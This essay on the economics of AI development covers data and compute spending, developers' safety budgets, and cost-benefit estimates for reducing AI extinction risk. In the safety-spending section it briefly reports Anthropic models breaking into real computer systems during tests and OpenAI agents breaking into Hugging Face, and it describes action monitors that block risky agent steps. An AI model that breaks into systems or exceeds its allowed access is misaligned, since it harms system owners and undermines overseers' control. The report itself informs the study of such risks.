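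Spending on those experts is growing fast. The Information reported that Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from developers of general-purpose models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026). *Feeding the machine* cites rough estimates from investors and industry insiders that laboratories spent more than $10 billion on data in 2025, mostly at about five companies, though it says there are no good statistics. Even $10 billion would be less than half of what OpenAI and Anthropic alone spent on compute that year.

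Much of this money buys post-training material such as reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated programs where a model practises a task and receives a grade. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a copy of PowerPoint with a scoring guide that consultants and designers helped to write. Post-training data can cost far more than the compute that uses it. Zhu and Kang estimate that the 600 expert annotations behind SkyRL-SQL, a small model for querying databases, cost about $60,000, while the final training run cost $360. The split may still have been right, because the rule is to compare what the next dollar would add, and another $360 of compute might have added almost nothing.

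Cunningham and colleagues list the share of research spending that goes to each input, including data, among the biggest unknowns in the economics of AI, and ask companies to publish it. If a developer follows the rule in the simple case, its spending shares show how large it thinks each input's exponent is relative to the others. For example, if it spends three times as much on compute as on data, it thinks compute's exponent is three times as large.

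### What a wrong price does

Suppose the developer in the simple case scrapes its text and underestimates the price of data by a factor of ten because it leaves out cleaning and lawsuits. It plans to spend $25 million on data but ends up paying $250 million, which brings total spending to $325 million. Its model is 58 percent better than the one it could have made with $100 million at the true price. If it had split the $325 million correctly, its model would have been 157 percent better than that $100 million model.

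When data is free, a developer may also collect more than it needs, as Anthropic's pirated books suggest. Even at $15 a copy, the books in the settlement would have cost more than $7 million, and somebody would probably have asked whether the company needed them all.

A developer that follows a recipe that assumes free data can plan to use more text than it can afford. In Bryant and Liu's example, the free-data plan calls for 320 billion unique tokens, which would cost 32 times the whole budget at their price for licensed text. Overpricing data causes the opposite problem. A developer that valued all text at what it would cost to write again would train repeatedly on a few documents and ignore new ones that it could get cheaply.

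A price of zero can be right for the developer but too low for society. If the model takes readers away from the people who wrote the text, that price leaves out their loss, and the developer will use more of the text than it would if it bore the cost.

When many of the records in a dataset are bad, the price per record understates the cost of usable data. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that Chinese developers have begun to calculate the return on the data they buy, run ablations, which measure a dataset's leave-one-out value, and blacklist suppliers whose data was a mess. A single record of a user's actions in an app can cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, or about $150 to $440. At 2,000 yuan each, 10,000 records cost about $3 million, enough to rent an H100 for about a million hours. If half the records are unusable, the developer should compare what the 5,000 good ones add with what a million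 GPU-hours would add.

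## How much safety work do developers do, and what does it cost them?

Safety work has almost no market price, so an outsider who wants a figure for it has to add up what a developer spends. The total measures the developer's effort, and developers publish only parts of that spending.

### What an outsider can count

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that at the end of November 2026 Anthropic was moving more than 100 people to work on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens had already moved, mostly from the teams that train models and run them for customers. One hundred people are about 2 percent of Anthropic's staff, which Mowshowitz puts at about 5,300 in September 2026 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus. If each costs $1 million a year, an invented figure, the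 move costs $100 million a year in pay. The opportunity cost is probably higher, since the group includes senior technical leaders and a company normally expects such people to bring in more than they earn.

Outside testing requires fees and staff time, and it can go wrong. During cybersecurity tests with an outside partner, a mistake left some of Anthropic's models connected to the internet, and those models got into real computer systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Anthropic then suspended some of its tests.

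Deployment safeguards are programs that check what a model does while people are using it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes those Anthropic uses on its own research agents. A monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August 2026 it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people look at about 50 of them. If each check by the first monitor cost a tenth of a cent, that monitor would cost about $1 million a month.

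It isn't obvious that all of that million should be counted under safety. A monitor that stops an agent from deleting a colleague's files would be worth running even if the company cared only about its own productivity. Security is similarly hard to classify, because locking up a model's weights (its parameters) protects them from competitors as well as criminals.

Some costs never appear in a company's accounts, because it doesn't record sales it turned down. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz discusses costly decisions that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has offered as evidence of good faith, including holding back a model called Mythos, strictly filtering questions about biology and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. If Anthropic would have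 made a decision anyway, the resulting loss shouldn't be counted as a cost of safety.

Refusing business is also cheaper when chips are scarce. If a developer turns away a customer who would have paid $10 million and sells the same capacity to the next customer for $9 million, the refusal costs it $1 million. Anthropic is short of compute, so it has given up less than the revenue it refused.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

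*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published on 17 September 2026, has the best public figure. In the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. The share was about 12 percent within the research that AI carried out.

Anthropic's count of safety work included alignment, evaluations and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Many projects advance both safety and capability. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also easier to sell. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic counted compute that advanced both equally as capability work,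 and that it calls its figures conservative for that reason. The opposite rule would have let the company raise its safety share by finding a safety benefit in work it was already doing. Anthropic's rule covers only projects that advance both equally, so someone at the company still had to judge which way each of the others leaned.

Safety work accounted for 6 percent of all research compute and 12 percent of the compute used by AI-led projects. The two figures cover different amounts of research, so they are not the ends of a range, although Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, presents them roughly that way. If AI-led projects used a quarter of the research compute, for example, safety's share of the rest was 4 percent.

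A single week is also a small sample. Suppose safety work uses 6 of a developer's 100 units of research compute, and the developer then starts a large training run that uses another 50. Safety's share falls to 4 percent, though the amount of safety work hasn't changed.

Compute also doesn't measure all the effort that goes into safety work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes the company's caveat that some safety research depends more on people than on chips. A team of ten studying one small model could use almost no compute and still cost several million dollars a year.

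Safety work may have cost Anthropic roughly $356 million in the first half of 2026, or 2 percent of its revenue. That is six percent of the $5.93 billion that Tom's Hardware estimated for the company's research and internal compute in those months. The estimate leaves out salaries and assumes that the July week was typical and that the two sources count the same work as research. It can't be checked against Anthropic's prospectus, whose three main costs, as reported, are serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing, with no total for safety.

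### How the definition changes the share

No other large developer appears to have published a comparable figure. Outsiders can count a company's safety papers, but that leaves out any work the company chooses not to publish. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that every developer log its compute, sort it into categories and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an outside auditor checking them.

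Dean and Larsen define safety work more strictly than Anthropic does. They would count any work that makes models more capable as capability work, even if it also makes them safer. Suppose that of 100 GPU-hours, 4 go to pure safety research, 4 to projects that are mostly about safety but also make the model more capable, 2 to projects that serve both aims equally and 90 to capability alone. Dean and Larsen would put safety at 4 percent. Anthropic's rule would presumably give 8 percent, and a company that counted anything with a safety benefit could report 10 percent.

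The result also depends on what the safety compute is a share of. Dean and Larsen give an example of a disclosure, with invented figures, in which 64 percent of a developer's compute goes to capability research, 4 percent to other research and 4 percent to classifiers that screen for misuse. The rest serves customers or sits idle. If all the other research is safety research, the same company could report any of these shares:

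| What counts as safety | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research only | All compute | 4% |
| Research only | Research compute | 6% |
| Research and classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Research and classifiers | Research compute plus classifiers | 11% |

An audit would catch some false labels. Dean and Larsen think that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies were trying to cheat. That would be accurate enough for their purpose of checking whether a developer has cut capability research from about two thirds of its compute to a fifth. But if they mean 6 percent of all compute, the error could be larger than the whole safety budget in their example.

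### A promise of 20 percent and a demand for a third

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI systems smarter than people. It set up a team called Superalignment to do the work and disbanded it less than a year later. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that its compute never came close to 20 percent. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 percent. In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI said it had promised the compute to AI safety in general, not to one team. That could be true, but OpenAI has not published a breakdown, so outsiders can't check it.

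The promise was also vague. According to Quartz, one person told Fortune that OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. And because the promise covered only compute secured by 2023, its share of the company's total would fall as supply grew. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew about threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Suppose the company had 100 units of compute in the first year and that growth continued. Over four years it would have 100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700, or 4,000 units. Safety work would get 20 of them at 5 units a year, or 0.5 percent of the total, and 80 at 20 units a year, or 2 percent. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise and still spent a smaller share on safety than Anthropic reported for that week in July.

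In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A third of Anthropic's $5.93 billion would be almost $2 billion in half a year, more than five times the $356 million.

That comparison is a little unfair, because Bengio and colleagues meant whole budgets, including salaries, and a broader set of problems. Suppose a developer spends $70 million of a $100 million research budget on compute and $30 million on staff. If safety gets 6 percent of the compute and a quarter of the staff, it gets $11.7 million, or nearly 12 percent of the budget. To reach a third without giving safety more compute, the developer would have to spend 97 percent of its staff money on safety.

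### What a delay costs

Delay may be the most expensive kind of safety work, and estimates of its cost vary enormously with the assumptions. Fortune reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks that summer after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company paused work on its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October. On 28 September it halted the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

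Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what these decisions cost. OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 comes to about $137 million a day, so the compute involved in the September pause was worth at most about $1.5 billion over eleven days. The loss must have been far smaller, because the company kept serving customers and could use the paused projects' chips for other work. If those projects normally used a quarter of the compute, the pause affected about $377 million worth. If the other work was 80 percent as valuable, the loss was about $75 million.

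A pause can also cost a developer part of its lead. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $200 million a month for six months, until a rival catches up. If the developer releases it six weeks late and the rival does not slow down, the advantage lasts four and a half months and the developer loses $300 million. If the rival also waits six weeks, the developer still gets its full six months, but starting six weeks later. At an interest rate of 15 percent a year, the delay costs it a little over $20 million. So a company can sincerely say that it can't afford to slow down alone but would hardly notice a slowdown that applied to everyone.

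By shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up the extra profit the model would have earned before its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

Anthropic has put back the start of training for its next model from November to January. Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post on techtrenches.dev, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, so outsiders cannot confirm the delay. The post adds that the company's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the news, though index funds also had to buy the shares that day. The share price is also weak evidence because Anthropic's prospectus had disclosed in October a delay of more than a month, so investors already knew about most of it when the shares began trading.

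The same post quotes Amodei on an earlier, longer delay. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, and Amodei thinks it probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Putting a dollar value on that lost lead would require guessing how many customers would have switched.

### Spending and risk

A developer's reported safety spending falls if it finds a way to run its monitors on half the chips and rises if it spends twice as much on a method that doesn't work, but neither change affects how safe it is. Relabelling work as safety research can raise the published share and also change which rules apply to the work. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, but it exempts safety research, and its own staff decide which projects are exempt.

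Spending more on one kind of safety work can also mean doing less of another. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the target date for the first phase of its "Moonshot R&D" projects from 15 May to 30 September to put the resources into a different safety goal, which it expected to do more good. If it judged correctly, the move reduced risk, even though total spending may have stayed the same.

Anthropic loses the same six weeks however much the delay reduces the danger, and Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much that is. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) takes Amodei to believe that the right choices can make the risks very small even if only the United States slows down. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. On Lifland's view, six weeks removes very little of the danger, while on Amodei's it could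 matter a good deal.

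## How much should society be willing to pay for safer AI?

A developer's spending on safety is a poor guide to what that safety is worth to everyone an accident could harm. Governments have had to decide what safer roads, medicines and power stations are worth, and they do so using the value of a statistical life.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer would die that year. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* uses this example to explain the value of a statistical life, which here is $10 million. This figure is not the price at which any particular person would agree to die.

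Platypus Economics also uses airbags to show how putting a dollar value on a life can settle a decision. American car buyers pay about $6 billion a year for airbags, which prevent about 5,000 deaths, so each life saved costs $1.2 million. At $10 million a life, the airbags are worth $50 billion, more than eight times what they cost.

The two usual ways to estimate willingness to pay are to survey people and to study their behaviour. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reports that European agencies tend to use surveys and American agencies tend to use behaviour, mainly wages. If a job carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 a year more than a similar safe job, its workers value a statistical life at $10 million. The extra pay may also compensate for noise or night shifts, and people who take dangerous jobs may mind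 danger less than others do, so the estimates vary. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

Richer people can pay more for safety, so estimates of how much people will pay for it rise with income. European estimates are about half the American ones. Reducing a worldwide danger is therefore valued less in poorer countries, even if everyone faces the same risk.

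### Jones's calculation

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this figure to the chance that AI kills everyone. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of US GDP per person, about $85,000. People can be willing to pay more than a year's income because they would be protecting perhaps 40 years of life. If the danger falls within the next two decades, $100,000 spread over that period is $5,000 a year, or roughly 5 percent of GDP.

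Jones compares this with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of Americans. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP in a year as people stayed at home, so it has already paid a sum of this size to reduce a smaller risk. Jones concedes the comparison is loose. Nobody chose the 4 percent as the right amount, and people who stayed at home were mostly protecting themselves.

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. How much to spend depends on how much of the risk the spending removes, and Jones built a model to work this out.

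### The model

A typical person has income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. The person chooses x to make this as large as possible:

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u is well-being from consumption now, and V is the value of the rest of the person's life, which β discounts slightly because it lies in the future. δ(x) is the chance that a catastrophe happens at the end of a dangerous period lasting T years. At the best x, the last dollar spent lowers well-being from consumption by as much as the extra chance of survival is worth.

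Spending lowers the risk according to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove. α measures how well the spending works. Jones sets it through a more intuitive number, ξ, which is the share of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent an entire year's GDP on the problem.

In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1 percent, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years. Jones values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption. He gives no weight to future generations and assumes that each additional dollar people give up hurts more than the last. The table shows his results when he changes one assumption at a time.

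| Case | Best spending each year, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
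| Some weight on future generations | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Spending falls when it works very badly and also when it works very well, because a smaller budget then does most of the job.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including initial risks from 0 to 2 percent. The best spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs. It was zero in 33.1 percent of them. Jones gives a rough test for when to spend nothing:

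ξ × T × W < 1

W is what people would pay to remove all the removable risk, as a share of a year's income. In the baseline, W is 0.6 and the test gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, which is above 1, so spending is worthwhile. If the initial risk were 0.1 percent, or if spending were one-fifth as effective, the result would fall below 1 and the best budget would be zero.

### The same sums in dollars

These percentages are hard to reconcile with the dollar figures Jones starts from. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 a person, cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. At $100,000 for each percentage point, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person. The first dollars spent reduce risk more than the average dollar, but their benefit is still less than half their cost.

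The model reaches 15.8 percent because its equations appear to include ten years of spending in the risk reduction but only one year of lost consumption in the cost. If both covered ten years, T would drop out of the test for whether to spend nothing, the test result would fall from 3 to 0.3, and the best baseline budget would be zero. More of the random runs would also give a budget of zero.

Spending on safety can still be justified, but only if the risk is larger or safety work is more effective than in the baseline. In the corrected equation, with the other parameters at their baseline values, spending becomes worthwhile at an initial risk of about 2.4 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, the best budget is about 8 percent of GDP a year.

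In slides from August 2025, Jones calls it "straightforward to justify" spending a more modest third of 1 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion a year. Over ten years that would cost about $2,900 for each American. At $10 million a life, the spending breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points, for instance from 1 percent to 0.97 percent. Under the baseline assumptions it would lower the risk by only about 0.012 points, so it would have to be about two and a half times as effective to break even.

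### How much risk a dollar removes

Without a measurement of ξ, Jones chose a value that seemed reasonable and then tried a wide range of others. Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about government spending from a much more favourable assumption.

Shulman and Thornley consider a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They judge that these measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the measures would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest official figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They assume that all the costs come at the start and all the benefits ten years later. Discounting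 at 7 percent a year reduces the value to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

Shulman and Thornley assume that spending $400 billion, about 1.4 percent of one year's American GDP, would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. That is about 20 times the reduction in Jones's baseline, where the same sum would cut the risk by only about 0.005 points. Their spending may in fact work somewhat better, because most of it goes on pandemics, where the government can buy vaccines, protective equipment and systems that detect new germs. To support the 0.1 points, they imagine a thousand worlds that all fit what we know about ours, and find it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate.

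Shulman and Thornley's total includes only about $10 billion for AI safety and governance, or $1 billion a year. Jones's $100 billion a year is a hundred times as much, though both papers conclude that governments spend too little. The smaller sum is much easier to defend, because on Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

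That calculation leaves out future generations. Many people who worry about human extinction point to the enormous number of people who might otherwise live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government can't use that argument, because it would justify imposing extreme costs on people today for tiny reductions in risk. They also think the argument is unnecessary, since about 80 percent of the years of life their measures would save are those of Americans already alive, and those years alone are worth about $517 billion.

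Jones's baseline also gives no weight to future generations. When he adds a future population the same size as today's, the value of avoiding extinction triples. In the dollar version of the baseline, the benefit of the first dollars spent then rises from less than half their cost to slightly more than their cost. Concern for future people can therefore justify spending that pure self-interest would not.

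### Actual spending

No government or company publishes a total for the world's spending on AI safety. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post written with the help of AI, claims that the world spends less than a thousandth of what Jones recommends, which the post puts at $290 billion a year or more. That would mean spending of less than $290 million a year.

The total is now probably higher than that. The rough estimate in the previous section put Anthropic's safety compute at $356 million for the first half of 2026, or about $700 million a year, before salaries. If the whole world spent five times as much as Anthropic, the total would be $3.5 billion. Jones's $100 billion would still be almost 30 times as much, but Shulman and Thornley's $1 billion a year would be less than a third of it. Their figure is for government spending, though, and companies choose work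 that suits their own products. The only US government AI safety programme they mention is $20 million in research grants.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

Jones's 1 percent is lower than most published estimates. He cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. Among six AI safety researchers in Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?*, those who gave a figure put the risk at 15 to 99.9 percent. Their estimates cover periods from a decade to a century, which explains part of the range.

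These numbers are judgements, and the people who give them often say so. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind AI, puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent over a few decades but calls it a gut feeling, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement*. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven regrets taking part in the survey that Jones cites and objects that it asked about extinction without describing how it would happen. Shulman and Thornley report that in an earlier survey, small changes in wording changed researchers' answers by implausibly large amounts.

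Jones argues in an interview with Stanford GSB (2026) that even a 1 percent risk justifies large action, so nobody needs to believe the high estimates. That holds for willingness to pay, since $100,000 a person at that risk is a lot of money. It is less secure for spending, because in the dollar version of the baseline the answer changes between a 1 and a 5 percent risk, and that range is well within the disagreement over the probability. A government that can't settle the probability could still compare projects by how much risk each removes per dollar, since the value of a life would be the same for all of them.

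### Does the figure carry over to extinction?

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from risks of around 1 in 10,000. Scaling these estimates up in proportion to a 10 percent risk implies that each American would pay $1 million, about twelve years of output per head, which few people could raise. Models in which each extra dollar given up is a greater loss than the last avoid this implausible result. In Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up 70 percent or more of yearly consumption to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. If people paid this for only a year or two, the total would be far below $1 million per person.

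A second difficulty is that nobody can buy safety from extinction for themselves alone. The economist Judith Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk* that people who stayed home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves, and a country that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. By contrast, if American money prevents an AI catastrophe, every other country benefits without paying.

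For comparison, Chevalier uses asteroids, a similar danger that governments already spend money to reduce. In 2022 NASA, the US space agency, deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path. Chevalier estimates that without such efforts, an asteroid would have about a 2.4 in a million chance each year of destroying the United States or a large part of it. If the programme halved that chance, it cut the risk over ten years by 12 in a million, which would save about 4,100 lives on average in a population of 340 million. If the programme cost $3 billion, a generous estimate, that is about $0.75 million per life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Chevalier takes as Jones's benchmark.

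Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States, which roughly matches its lower value of a statistical life. Other countries spend almost nothing. Public opposition doesn't explain the low budgets. In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA should not do such work.

The $0.75 million asteroid figure is weaker evidence of how much the government values a life than it seems. Airbags save lives at $1.2 million each, but that doesn't mean Americans value a life at only $1.2 million, because once every car has airbags, buying more won't save more lives. The asteroid figure shows what the government thinks a life is worth only if more money would have saved more lives at the same cost. Chevalier states this assumption and accepts that the true value may be higher.

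The comparison with asteroid defense is better evidence about politics. Congress ordered NASA in 2005 to find large asteroids, then left the work mostly unfunded for a decade. Chevalier suggests that the public may find tiny probabilities hard to judge, or may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of everyone's deaths. Either would be a bigger obstacle to funding AI safety, because the probability of an AI catastrophe is in dispute. She notes that, as of September 2025, the President and Congress had kept asteroid spending in their 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk.

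If the United States slowed its AI development, poorer countries with more to gain from fast growth might speed theirs up, cancelling some of the benefit. Chevalier concludes that spending on Jones's scale would need new forms of international agreement.

Shulman and Thornley partly answer the problem of shared benefits. Their measures pass a cost-benefit test even when they count only American lives, so the United States would gain by acting alone. A measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by the same 0.1 percentage points would cost more than the $646 billion it is worth to Americans, but it could still be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. Jones sees the same gap between private and shared benefit within the AI industry and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

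### The price of delay

Society can also accept slower AI progress in exchange for safety. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* reports that in September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies agreed with Anthropic's Dario Amodei that the industry should slow its most advanced work. If AI would cure diseases and make people richer, slowing it would mean more deaths and lower incomes in the meantime.

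Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. Suppose AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. If people survived 40 years of this, they would be about 45 times richer, but the chance of dying along the way would be about one in three. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, people should take that risk. If well-being instead approaches a ceiling as income rises, the acceptable risk falls to 2 percent or lower.

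The result changes if AI also improves medicine enough to halve death rates. People whose well-being approaches a ceiling as they get richer should then accept about a 25 percent risk of dying from AI. Jones argues that everyone dies of something, whether cancer or AI, so what matters is the total risk. Extra years of life also remain valuable to people who already have all the goods they want.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this reasoning further. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day. In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live without it. With it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that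 launching it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

This compares launching now with never launching, but a government is more likely to be deciding how long to wait. Bostrom's results for that decision are milder. When the initial risk is low, his model usually recommends launching at once. At higher risks it typically recommends waiting a few years, or longer if people care less about the distant future. Waiting is least useful when safety work makes no progress, and soon becomes unnecessary when progress is very fast.

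If a successful launch would stop nearly all ordinary deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about 62 million deaths, around 0.75 percent of the world's population. By this rough estimate, the delay would save lives overall if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A six-week delay, like the one Anthropic has announced for its next model, would need to cut it by about 0.09 points. But one company's delay would slow the whole field very little, so both the added deaths and the safety benefit would probably be much smaller.

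Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, calls Bostrom's position reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the calculation ignores people not yet born, who would never live if humanity went extinct. He also doubts that it reflects what living people want, because he thinks most would refuse to accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

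Bostrom accepts part of this. In a note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he warns readers not to fixate on the numbers and says other important factors are missing. He defends the exercise as one component of a fuller moral view. Häggström's point about preferences matters most for willingness to pay, because the method rests on what people would actually choose. If they would refuse Bostrom's gamble, a government can't infer from life expectancy that they want it. But few people have been asked to weigh the gamble against their own likely death from heart disease or cancer.

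In Jones's spending model, AI arrives on schedule however much people spend on safety, so there is no tradeoff between safety spending and delay. Extra money for safety research does not delay AI as long as it does not take chips or engineers away from AI development, whereas a pause does. If the benefits of AI are as large as Bostrom supposes, there is a further reason to fund safety research, because faster progress in it would shorten the wait for those benefits as well as lower the risk.

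### Asking the public

Surveys could test Häggström's claim about what people want. Many pollsters have asked Americans whether they would accept slower AI in return for safety, and most respondents choose safety. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup survey in which 80 percent wanted the government to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent preferred speed. In a September 2026 Politico poll of 2,064 adults, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48 percent would pause AI development to reduce the risk, 31 percent would continue and 22 percent did not know.

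Support for safer AI can shrink when people are asked to accept a specific sacrifice. Fathom, a non-profit, surveyed 2,036 Americans in early 2026. Respondents rated 20 principles for a good future with AI, then considered them again alongside costs such as higher taxpayer spending or legal liability for companies. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that child safety, corporate accountability and verifiable standards stayed at the top. Support for international cooperation fell from 47 to 34 percent when it required the United States to give up control. Chevalier thinks large spending would need this kind of agreement. The prospect of a rival getting ahead seems to deter people less. Change Research's April 2026 survey, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, found that most voters preferred stricter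 rules even if China might take the lead.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries. Researchers show people packages of policies whose features vary at random, then infer from their choices how much each feature matters to them. Here the features included whether rules favour innovation or safety, and whether governments or companies oversee AI. If one feature were a yearly tax, the same method would estimate how much money people are willing to pay for the others.

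No published survey appears to have asked people how much they would pay for safer AI. Economists would normally describe a programme, tell each respondent what it would cost them per year, and ask whether they would accept it, varying the cost from person to person. Suppose 70 percent accept $100, 40 percent accept $400 and 20 percent accept $1,000. Then 30 percent would pay at least $100 but not $400, 20 percent would pay at least $400 but not $1,000, and 20 percent would pay at least $1,000, so the average is at least $310. Jones's $100 billion a year would cost about $290 per American.

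Survey respondents can't decide what a safety programme is worth to them unless the researchers tell them how much it would reduce the risk, and the researchers would have to make that number up.

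## What is safety work worth to the company that pays for it?

A developer gains from its safety work mainly by avoiding losses. Fewer accidents mean fewer lawsuits and fines, and less money spent on refunds, repairs and staff time. Customers who trust the product stay with it, and regulators are more likely to let the developer keep operating. If a government suspended a model that earned $10 million a day, the developer would lose $300 million in revenue over 30 days, plus any legal costs.

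Legal claims may be the largest of these costs. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers who specialise in AI estimate the biggest developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Those insurers gain if their customers are worried, but they have a legal argument. American law has largely shielded websites from liability for what their users post, but it may protect AI companies less because their models help write the content.

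### When a company bears only part of the loss

An invented example shows how far private and social value can pull apart. A company spends z million dollars on safety, which cuts an expected loss of L million to L/(1 + z). Its total cost is

z + L/(1 + z)

which is lowest when z = √L − 1. If the company would bear a loss of 100, it spends 9. If the loss to everyone, including the company, is 2,500, the right amount is 49.

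| Loss the company bears | Its spending | Loss that remains for society | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 250 | 259 |
| 900 | 29 | 83 | 112 |
| 2,500 | 49 | 50 | 99 |

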